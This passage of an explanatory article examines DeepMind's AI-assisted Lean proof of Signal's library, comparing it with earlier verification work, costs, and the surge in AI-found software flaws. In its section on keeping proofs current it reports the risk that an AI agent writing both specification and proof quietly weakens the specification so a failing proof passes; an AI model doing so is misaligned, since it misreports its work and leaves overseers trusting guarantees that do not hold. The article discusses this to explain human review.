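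Rechecking the proof this way should be practical. con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, with 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. If checking time grew in proportion to length, the Signal proof would take less than five minutes, although proofs about machine code may need more calculation per line. Compiling the proof will probably take longer than checking it.

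Even a perfect kernel doesn't protect a reader from bugs in the software around it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a tiny, meaningless "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The kernel's logic was sound, but a basic function for extracting part of a text went wrong when given an extremely high position. The developers have since fixed this too. The bug is a good reason to export a proof and check it with separate programs instead of trusting the check marks in an editor.

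### How others checked a longer proof within a day

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper to go with it. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches their checks to Buzzard's four questions, which makes it easy to compare them with the position of the Signal proof in early December:

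| Question | Riemann hypothesis | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match the claim? | Yes, because Mathlib already contained the statement | DeepMind's experts approved the specifications |
| Does it compile? | Yes, on the machines of at least two outside researchers | Yes, according to DeepMind |
| Does it prove that statement? | Yes, according to two independent tools | Yes, according to DeepMind's screening |
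| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Several independent kernels accepted it | Lean's kernel accepted it |

The Riemann proof is more than two and a half times as long as the one for Signal, so length did not prevent a quick verdict. The verdict was possible because the Riemann hypothesis fits in a few lines of Lean, and mathematicians had written and checked those lines, and the definitions behind them, long before Alpöge's proof existed. Those mathematicians had no connection to the proof, so nobody could suspect them of adjusting the statement or definitions to make it work.

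No such statement already existed for Signal, so DeepMind's team wrote its own definitions of the attacker, the protocol and the processor, and then proved theorems about them. Given a large enough computer, outsiders could probably also answer the last three questions about the Signal proof in a day or two, but the first would take them weeks.

An independent library of specifications would leave readers less to check in each new proof. For example, cryptographers could agree on a Lean definition of forward secrecy for messaging, which several teams could then use. ARM's instruction set is an even better candidate, because everyone who verifies programs for ARM processors needs the same description of it.

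### Reactions from outside DeepMind

Ehren Kret, Signal's technology chief, welcomed the result. He co-wrote the PQXDH specification, which makes him well informed but not neutral. He does not say in his comment that Signal has rerun the proof.

Schneier, a respected cryptographer, wrote "This seems like a good thing" and otherwise left the description to WIRED and DeepMind. His comment is a favorable first impression, not a review.

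The discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, was larger and more critical. Ganglani counted 182 comments within about 18 hours and reports that the sharpest were about the gap between what the proof covers and what the publicity implies. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the proof.

The paper's nine authors include people well qualified to write the specifications, such as Jonathan Katz, who co-wrote a widely used cryptography textbook. But authors tend to overlook their own mistakes, so cryptographers value outside review. As of early December 2026, no cryptographer or Lean developer outside Google and Signal appears to have published a review of the 26,000 trusted lines, and no outside group appears to have announced a complete rerun.

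This silence after less than four weeks isn't evidence of a problem. Experts dropped other work to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question in mathematics. Reading someone else's description of a processor is less exciting. A rerun would be the easiest first step and would settle whether Lean accepts the proof. A cryptographer with a week to spare could do more good by reading every definition that a single theorem depends on, such as the one on message authentication.

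## Whether it was the first of its kind, and how much faster it was

DeepMind made two claims to be first. VPNLab reports that the company made the broader one in its announcement, saying nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol before, with or without AI. In their abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues claim the first proofs that link such a protocol's security guarantees to "unmodified code" that many people already rely on.

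The broad claim depends on what counts as verifying an implementation. A proof that one hash function in a messaging library gives the right output is formal verification of part of an implementation, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can read users' messages. The paper's wording leaves less room for argument. Refuting it would require an earlier proof of a security guarantee, such as forward secrecy, for code that many people already used and nobody had rewritten for the proof.

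### Earlier proofs about Signal's design

Most earlier proofs about Signal concern its design. In 2019, for example, Joël Alwen, Sandro Coretti and Yevgeniy Dodis split the Double Ratchet into a part that produces fresh secrets, one that mixes them into the root key, and one that encrypts messages with a chain of keys. They proved that the protocol is secure if each part has certain properties. The fresh secrets don't have to come from Diffie-Hellman, so the proof also applies to a ratchet that gets them from a KEM.

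The analysis of PQXDH had a more direct effect on Signal. The paper that came out of Cryspen's work on the handshake, by Bhargavan, Charlie Jacomme, Franziskus Kiefer and Signal's Rolfe Schmidt, used both a symbolic and a computational tool, as DeepMind's team later used both models. It described two main weaknesses in the specification:

- *Mixing up keys.* Bob signs his Diffie-Hellman prekey and his quantum-resistant prekey with the same identity key. The original text didn't require phones to encode the two so that nobody could mistake one for the other. A malicious server might then have given Alice a signed Diffie-Hellman key where she expected a KEM key, and nothing guaranteed that the secret she wrapped with it would stay secret.
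- *Wrapping a secret twice.* Suppose one of Bob's quantum-resistant prekeys leaks. With some KEMs, a malicious server could give Alice that key, unwrap her secret, and wrap the same secret again for another of Bob's prekeys. Alice and Bob would compute the same shared key without noticing that they had used different prekeys. One leaked prekey could thus weaken handshakes in which Bob's phone used a sound one.

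Attackers couldn't exploit either weakness in the Signal app. Its public keys begin with a byte that shows their type. It also used Kyber, a KEM that computes each secret partly from the public key, so the server can't wrap the same secret for a different key. Another app that followed the original specification with a different KEM could have been vulnerable. Signal revised the specification, so people had already corrected the handshake in DeepMind's proof with the help of formal verification.

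### Earlier proofs about code

For a long time, researchers who wanted a proof about a working program usually wrote the program themselves. In 2013 Bhargavan and colleagues presented miTLS, a new implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They proved its security in the computational model, and it could communicate with ordinary browsers and servers. But those browsers and servers still used other TLS code, which the proof didn't cover.

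Researchers have reimplemented Signal for the same reason. In 2017 Nadim Kobeissi, Bhargavan and Bruno Blanchet used ProScript, a subset of JavaScript. In 2019 Jonathan Protzenko and colleagues wrote LibSignal\* in the verification language F\*. They proved that it computes what the protocol prescribes. They also proved that it never branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address, which prevents the most common timing leaks. DeepMind's proof doesn't cover such leaks.

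Amazon instead verified parts of s2n, a TLS library it was already using. Andrey Chudnov and colleagues described the proofs in 2018. Among other things, the proofs show that the code for authentication tags computes the right values and that the handshake takes its steps in an order the standard allows. Amazon reruns them when its engineers change the code. If this counts as verifying an implementation, DeepMind's broad claim is wrong, because TLS is even more widely deployed than the Signal protocol. But the proofs leave out much of s2n and don't show that the session key stays secret from an attacker on the network.

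Signal checks its own code for SPQR in a similar way. A tool called hax translates the Rust source into F\*, and Signal reruns the proofs as the code changes. According to Connell and Schmidt's post about SPQR, these proofs show that important functions give the right results and that the code never panics, Rust's term for stopping on an error. In separate work, Signal and Cryspen analysed the security of SPQR's design with a symbolic tool. No single theorem connects that analysis to the code proofs, so people have to judge whether the code follows the analysed design.

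There are also proofs about the primitives that Signal uses. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library in Signal, without changing its executable code. The proof covers the library's portable version but not the faster ones that use special processor instructions. It gives Signal's users more reason to trust the curve arithmetic, which DeepMind assumed to be correct in its theorems.

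The strongest challenge to the paper's claim is a 2025 study by Linard Arquint and colleagues. They proved that the key exchange in a production program written in Go, with more than 100,000 lines, keeps the key secret and that both sides agree on it. They verified about 1 percent of the code in detail and used automatic analysis to show that the rest couldn't undermine the result. This is a protocol-level guarantee about a large existing program, but the key exchange belongs to one product, while many apps use Signal's protocol, and the proof is about source code.

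| Work | Level | Code | What the proofs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses of the Double Ratchet and PQXDH | Design | None | Security of the protocol |
| miTLS | Source | New | Security of the protocol |
| LibSignal\* | Source | New | Correct results, no common timing leaks |
| Amazon's s2n | Source | Deployed | Correctness of some parts |
| Signal's checks on SPQR | Source | Deployed | Correct key functions, no panics |
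| CryptoProver on curve25519-dalek | Source | Deployed | Correct arithmetic |
| Arquint and colleagues' Go program | Source | Existing | Security of one key exchange |
| DeepMind's proof | Machine code | Deployed library in a new test program | Security of the protocol |

Machine-level security proofs also have a precedent outside cryptography. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls what all other programs can do. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports a proof by the company Proofcraft that the kernel's code for 64-bit ARM stops applications from learning information without permission. For an older ARM version, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein showed by 2013 that the compiled kernel behaves as its C source code does.

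The announcement's claim is therefore too broad, unless "verified" means proving the security of the whole protocol as implemented in the code. The paper's claim is more convincing, because none of the earlier projects above links guarantees such as post-compromise security to the existing code of a protocol as widely used as Signal's. However, Arquint and colleagues had already made the same kind of link for a simpler protocol, which makes the advance look smaller.

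According to VPNLab's editors, the DeepMind team's work also built partly on earlier formal verification of Signal done without AI, but they don't name it. The earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet in which the team found errors is a likely candidate, since the team had to work through it closely to find them.

### Signal Shot, the public project to verify libsignal

Seven months before DeepMind's announcement, Signal had joined Signal Shot, a public project with nearly the same aim. It is meant to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. The Lean project lists three partners in Signal Shot: Signal, represented by Schmidt; the Beneficial AI Foundation, represented by the physicist Max Tegmark; and the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *Software Verification in Lean* that the foundation and Lean's developers announced the project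 as a challenge to the community at a workshop in Paris on 20 April 2026.

In *Why Lean?*, a talk given before the launch, De Moura (2026) hoped that the project would become the "Liquid Tensor Experiment of Software Verification". That experiment began in December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem because he was not fully sure of its proof. Volunteers split the proof into small pieces on a public website and finished checking it in Lean in July 2022.

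Signal Shot lends itself to the same division of labour, because a library consists of functions that people can verify one at a time. Tegmark (2026) presents the foundation's tools for this, including a map that shows which functions depend on which others and how far the proof of each has come. The project involves three kinds of work:

- *Primitives.* The foundation is verifying curve25519-dalek in Lean and keeps a public list of open tasks.
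- *The protocol's design.* Braga, in *PQXDH in Lean*, defines X3DH and PQXDH in Lean, following the paper by Bhargavan, Schmidt and their colleagues. Braga takes the algebra behind Diffie-Hellman from Mathlib and uses another Lean library for security games, such as the one in which Mallory guesses a coin toss.
- *libsignal's code.* De Moura's plan is to translate the Rust into Lean with Aeneas and then prove it correct with the help of AI.

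De Moura said in April that the readiness of the surrounding tools, rather than the ability of AI, now limited such projects. As evidence, he cited the Lean version of zlib, a compression library that a general-purpose AI had translated from C. The AI had also proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. DeepMind's result supports his view of what AI can do. Its team also avoided one of the obstacles he had in mind by working on machine code, so it didn't have to wait for a tool that could handle every feature of Rust.

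Signal Shot is still worth finishing. A proof about the Rust source would apply to the code that Signal's Android and iOS apps share, though readers would have to trust the compiler. Signal's engineers would probably find the proof easier to maintain, since they write Rust and could see which function a failed proof belonged to. Verified primitives would also remove an assumption from the security argument.

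The two efforts could share some work. DeepMind's definitions of the attacker and of properties such as forward secrecy are also in Lean, and they needn't depend on the processor. Signal Shot would still have to prove that the translated Rust follows the same model of the protocol. Chaudhuri and Kohli already sit with de Moura on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science that Signal Shot plans to use.

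### Four weeks compared with other projects

Five specialists directed DeepMind's agents, according to Antipov. If all five worked full-time for the four weeks, they spent 20 person-weeks on the project, or less than half a person-year.

People often cite seL4 to show how much labour formal verification used to take. In 2009 Klein and colleagues reported that proving its 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires took about 11 person-years. Research and general tools took another 9 person-years. At 46 working weeks a year, 11 person-years is 506 person-weeks, or about 25 times the labour DeepMind's team used.

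However, the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification describes, while DeepMind's team proved particular security properties and assumed that the primitives work. The seL4 team was also learning how to do something new. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take 6 person-years, about 14 times DeepMind's labour.

A more recent project had a smaller estimated speedup. Move is a programming language for blockchains, and its borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The Lean project describes an AI-assisted proof about this checker that took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which makes the work four to five times as fast. The people who did the work with AI made the estimate, and nobody tested it by repeating the whole proof by hand.

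Arquint and colleagues spent less than three person-months on the detailed part of their work on the Go program, less than DeepMind's 20 person-weeks. This suggests that such proofs did not always take years in the past, although their key exchange was simpler and they could leave most of the program to automatic analysis.

| Project | What people proved | Lines of proof | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
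| seL4, 2009 | A kernel's C code meets its full specification | 200,000 | 11 person-years, plus 9 for research and tools |
| Go program, 2025 | A key exchange is secure | Not comparable | Under 3 person-months for the detailed part |
| Move borrow checker, 2026 | Rules for references in a language | 39,000 | 27 working days, with AI |
| Signal test program, 2026 | Security of the protocol in machine code | 6.5 million | Up to 20 person-weeks, with AI |

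Without AI, five people would have needed about four months for the Signal proof if the ratio from Move applied, or about two years with the ratio of 25 from seL4. Neither figure is a good estimate, because nobody has done the same job both with and without AI. A team without AI would also have chosen a different method, such as a proof about the source code, rather than write millions of lines about individual instructions.

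The saving in calendar time may matter more than the saving in labour. Doing seL4's 11 person-years of work in four weeks would have taken more than 120 experts, who would have spent much of that time explaining things to one another. Many agents can work in parallel, and Lean immediately checks whether their pieces fit together. Finishing in four weeks rather than two years also makes it possible for a proof to keep up with a library that changes every few months.

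### Why line counts mislead

Counting lines per person-year makes DeepMind's team look far more productive than comparing labour does. The seL4 proof comes to about 18,000 lines per person-year and the Signal proof to about 15 million, which suggests a speed-up of more than 800 times, but the labour differs by a factor of only 25.

The main reason is that the same fact can have a short proof or a long one. Suppose we want to show that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number from 1 to 1,000. We could check each number on its own line: 1 + 1 = 2, 4 + 2 = 6, 9 + 3 = 12, and so on for 1,000 lines. Or we could write:

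**n² + n = n × (n + 1)**

One of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so their product is even. This proof takes two lines and works for every whole number, not just the first thousand. Measured by line count, the worse proof took 500 times as much work.

People look for short proofs because typing a thousand lines is tedious. Agents can easily write long ones, and Lean accepts both. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), a study of Microsoft's SymCrypt, confirms that its agents wrote longer proofs than people do. The researchers used prompts and Lean's automation to limit their length. The agents produced about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, averaging roughly 25 lines each, and only 14 proofs were longer than 500 lines.

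The comparison also depends on the level of the code being verified. The Signal proof has about 46 lines for every machine instruction, and seL4 has about 23 for every line of C. A line of C often becomes several instructions, and each instruction needs its own argument about registers and memory. The SymCrypt figure also leaves out theorem statements and supporting definitions, which other projects may count.

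The number of instructions is a slightly better measure of size, but it doesn't reflect how hard they are to reason about. A thousand instructions that copy data are easier to reason about than fifty that decide whether to accept a message with an old key.

### What the four weeks leave out

The four weeks cover only this project, and DeepMind's team built on years of earlier work. Lean had been in development for 13 years, and DeepMind had spent more than two years on systems that write Lean proofs. Cryptographers had defined forward secrecy and post-compromise security for messaging, and Signal had published detailed specifications. AlphaProof Code also needed a description of the ARM processor and agents that could use it. Antipov and VPNLab's editors don't say in their accounts whether that work took place during the four weeks.

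It would be unfair to count all of this earlier work toward the Signal proof's time. But another project could expect the same speed only if the tools and definitions it needed already existed. A team verifying another program for 64-bit ARM could reuse the processor description, but not the definitions of Signal's security goals. If the program implemented a less studied protocol, the team might need far longer to decide what to prove.

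Similarly, CryptoProver verifies a production library "in hours" only after people have supplied the requirements for the library's main functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts. Writing these from scratch could easily take longer than the proof.

The figure of 20 person-weeks may also leave out some human work. The paper has nine authors, but Antipov counts five specialists, and Signal's staff gave feedback. Outside reviewers will need time as well.

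The cost of computing is the largest unknown. DeepMind didn't disclose what the experiment cost, Antipov reports. The final 6.5 million lines of Lean would cost about $1,000 to write out if a line averages 15 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and a model costs $10 per million tokens of output. But Google told WIRED that the approach is computationally demanding, so most of the expense must lie elsewhere, such as in failed attempts and in rereading long files before each new step.

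The SymCrypt study gives more detail about cost. It reports an average of a few dollars per line of Rust for verifying code from scratch, with large differences between algorithms and models. At $3 a line, verifying a library of 10,000 lines would cost $30,000, which is less than many companies pay for a security audit. The Signal proof could have cost much more per line of source code, because it extends to machine instructions and covers security against an attacker as well as correct results.

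Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI can make formal verification, once too expensive for most software, practical for real-world systems. Chaudhuri's caution to WIRED about scaling up the approach seems justified, given the size of ordinary programs. The Signal test program has 560 KB of code. An app with 100 MB of machine code would have about 25 million instructions, and at 46 lines of proof per instruction, its proof would be more than a billion lines long. Agents might learn to write shorter proofs, but for now it makes more sense to verify a small, important component than a whole app.

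## Proof as a defence against software flaws found by AI

Against the background of 2026, the case that Chaudhuri and colleagues make for proof over bug hunting has four steps:

1. AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.
2. Finding and fixing is never finished, because nobody can tell when the last flaw has gone.
3. A proof excludes every flaw that would break the stated property, however clever the attacker.
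4. AI makes such proofs affordable.

### Are people falling behind?

Researchers and companies register newly found flaws in a public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The total for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

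These figures measure how many flaws people find. Vendors often publish an entry together with the fix, so many of the 100,000 entries describe flaws that can already be patched. Attackers use only about 1.4% of them, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed steady. At that rate, doubling the number of flaws still doubles the number exploited, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

Google's researchers use a narrower count and also see a rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers moving faster on flaws that are already public. Publishing a fix therefore doesn't end the danger for people who haven't installed it.

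Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives some evidence about the pace of repairs. Since April 2026 it has given selected organisations access to a powerful model, Mythos, to find flaws in important software. A public ledger tracks part of what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger on 2 November:

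| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

About one in 23 of the flaws that maintainers knew about were marked as fixed in the ledger. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger had grown by 4,613 entries since early September, while the number of fixes had risen by only 15.

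VulnCheck also makes the record look far worse by unfairly comparing the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's dashboard. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the larger number counts candidates, of which outside reviewers had examined only 6,376. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

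The ledger was also soon out of date. By 30 November Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The company said it had meanwhile fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. An organisation with paid engineers and the best models can evidently fix flaws in large numbers. The backlog is a much greater burden for open-source projects, where a few volunteers may maintain code that millions of people use.

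Those volunteers also have to deal with false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. Six were real but minor, and nine were still open. A Lean proof doesn't need this kind of sorting, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. Reports of flaws could avoid it too if they came with machine-checked proofs of insecurity, like those DeepMind's agents wrote for the two old Signal bugs.

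### Could faster patching be enough?

DeepMind is also working on faster repairs. In October 2025, Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn introduced CodeMender, a DeepMind agent that writes patches for security flaws and tests whether they break anything else. In its first six months, it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. People reviewed every patch before submission.

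CodeMender can work on a large existing program without anyone first writing a specification of the whole program. It can also remove several flaws at once. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. If a program then tries to write past the end of an annotated memory buffer, it stops instead of overwriting other data.

Anthropic expects repairs to speed up generally. From January 2027, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives software makers 30 days before the company publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90. One reason for the change is that models can now help write fixes. Another is that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic accepts that some repairs will take longer, for instance in critical infrastructure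 or where a technical standard has to change.

Whether patching can ever catch up depends on how many flaws there are. The security researcher Dan Geer asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing 15 flaws makes an attacker's job much harder if the program has 20, but changes almost nothing if it has 20,000.

Rediscovery gives a rough way to tell. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 of them are the same, each team has found about half of what there is to find, so the total is about 200. If only five are the same, the total is about 2,000:

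**estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common**

Anthropic's report of growing rediscovery is therefore encouraging for defenders, because it suggests that a thorough search with a good model can remove many of the flaws that an attacker with a similar model would find. But the estimate leaves out flaws that neither team can find, and next year's models may find them. Engineers also keep adding code that contains new flaws. Patching can make a program much safer, but nobody can show that it has removed every flaw.

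### Which flaws a proof would exclude

Tests of C compilers provide good evidence that proofs hold up against a long automated search for bugs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by compiling randomly generated programs. They tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, for about six years of processor time. They found no case where its verified part produced a wrong program, though they did find errors in parts the proof didn't cover.

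Pedro Fonseca and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2017, when they examined three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs in the specifications, in the verification tools, and where the verified code met the rest of the system, but none in the verified protocols. A clever attacker would look for flaws in a verified program in the same places.

A proof like Signal's would deal with common flaws as follows:

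| Flaw | Excluded? | What else people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check on a key or signature | Yes, if it would let someone forge or read a message | |
| Memory error in the covered code | Yes, under the same condition | A proof of memory safety, to exclude the others |
| Crash on a malformed message | No | A theorem that the program always carries on |
| Missing permission check on a website | No | A precise rule for who may see what |
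| One user's text running as code in another's browser | No | A description of how browsers treat every page |
| Stolen password | No | Protection outside the program |

MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, ranked the two website flaws first (text that runs as code) and fourth (missing permission checks) in its 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Theorems about encryption don't cover either flaw, so verifying a site's encryption would not rule out some of its most likely problems.

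### What the zlib proof guarantees

The choice of theorem matters just as much in the zlib proof that de Moura cited in April. The AI's Lean version of this compression library first passed the original's tests. The theorem then covers any data under one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level:

**decompress(compress(data, level)) = data**

This is an excellent guarantee for people who want to recover their files. The AI had no special training in proving theorems, which supports DeepMind's claim that proofs are becoming affordable.

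The theorem is less useful against an attacker because it covers only data that the library itself has compressed, and a hostile file may never have been through a compressor. More theorems would have to establish what the program does with such files. The equation would also be true of a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that files get smaller.

Programs that use the original C library benefit from the proof only if they switch to the Lean version. Users of the Lean version also depend on Lean's runtime, where fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow. DeepMind verified libsignal's existing code, so programs that use it don't have to switch to a new version to benefit.

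### Keeping a proof up to date

Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how the company sets up clients' projects to rerun the proofs after every saved change to the code. When a proof fails and the agents can't repair it, people have to find out whether the new code is wrong, the proof is merely difficult, or the requirement has changed.

Proof can stop a new flaw before release, whereas patching usually begins afterwards. But repairing the proof when the code changes has to be much quicker than writing the original. Repeating DeepMind's four-week project for each of libsignal's 17 version updates between April and November would have taken 68 weeks.

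The agents also must not make a failed proof pass by quietly weakening the specification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* identifies this as a risk whenever an agent writes both the specification and the proof. People therefore need to approve all changes to the specification, even those that look routine. In an emergency, a company may also have to release a patch before repairing the proof.

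The verification tools change too. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes tools and libraries that depended on different versions of Lean. The team couldn't combine them in one project until the maintainers agreed on a common version.

### A messaging library and a web application

A messaging library is a good candidate for proof because its main requirement is short and stable. Only the sender and recipient should be able to read a message. Signal has replaced its handshake and extended its ratchet over the past decade, but this requirement hasn't changed.

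A large web application for sharing documents, by contrast, might start with the rule that only people with permission can open a document. The company then adds links that anyone can open, previews in search results, and access for support staff, each of which changes what "permission" means. If engineers release new features every week, somebody has to revise the specification every week too, and a proof that the code meets last week's rule may be worthless.

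Parts of the application can still have stable requirements. Cedar, a program from Amazon's cloud business, checks whether a company's written policies allow a user to do something. De Moura lists it among the software verified in Lean. Engineers who use Cedar in an application can rely on it to apply the policies correctly, but they must still write sensible policies and make sure that the application calls Cedar every time.

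Some requirements are also the same for almost every program, such as never writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Languages like Rust enforce this automatically in most code, without anyone writing a specification for each program. Google reported in 2025 that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, from 76% in 2019, after it began writing new code in such languages. For a web application, this kind of protection is more realistic than proving that the site does everything it should.

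Even Runtime Verification, which sells proofs, recommends verifying only a program's critical core. It suggests verifying the code that handles cryptography, file reading, access rules and sums of money, and leaving the code that connects these parts to ordinary testing.

### What the costs imply

The following table uses the earlier figure of $3 per line of Rust, which is based on *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. It assumes that engineers change 2% of the lines each week and verify them again at the same price. The sizes are examples.

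| | Messaging library | Web application |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| First proof | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Upkeep per week | $600 | $60,000 |
| Upkeep per year | About $31,000 | About $3.1 million |

The library's bill is small for software that protects millions of people. The web application's owner would pay another $3 million every year. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the estimate comes from cryptographic code, which has published standards to prove it against. A small change to the code can also break proofs about unchanged lines.

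Computing will probably get cheaper, but people's time may not. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports that AI cut the cost of assurance by a factor of roughly 20 to 40 in its project. If specification and review make up 20% of the cost of a traditional project and the proof makes up 80%, a proof that is 30 times cheaper reduces the total to about 23% of the original. Even a free proof would leave it at 20%.

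### Will verified software become normal?

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argues that AI greatly reduces the work of writing proofs while producing more code than people can review. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than read the code himself. De Moura is similarly optimistic.

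In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against relying on proofs that programs are correct. They said that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read, discuss and reuse its proof, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Lean's kernel largely answers this objection because it checks proofs mechanically. De Millo and his colleagues also objected that real programs have long, untidy requirements that keep changing. AI has not removed that difficulty, as the document-sharing example shows.

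Klaus and colleagues make a recent version of the argument, based on their own work on cryptographic code. AI provers saved them time on routine proofs, but people still had to design the specifications and choose the right mathematical abstractions. They expected the division of labour to shift as the provers improved, and DeepMind's agents have since proved far more without help. Choosing what to prove is harder to delegate to AI. *The Prover Is the Judge* concludes that an agent can achieve only what it gets feedback on, and Lean gives no feedback on whether a requirement matches what users want.

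Another objection is that the program may be the wrong thing to protect. A commenter called JG6 wrote under Schneier's post, "If you don't have end-point security, you've got worse than nothing." Clive Robinson agreed, and added that one strong link in a weak chain can do more harm than good. People who hear that Signal's encryption has a mathematical proof may trust it with secrets they would otherwise have kept off their phones.

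This is a good reason to describe the proof's limits clearly, but "worse than nothing" goes too far. Somebody who takes over Alice's phone can read only her conversations, but a flaw in the shared encryption code could expose millions of people at once.
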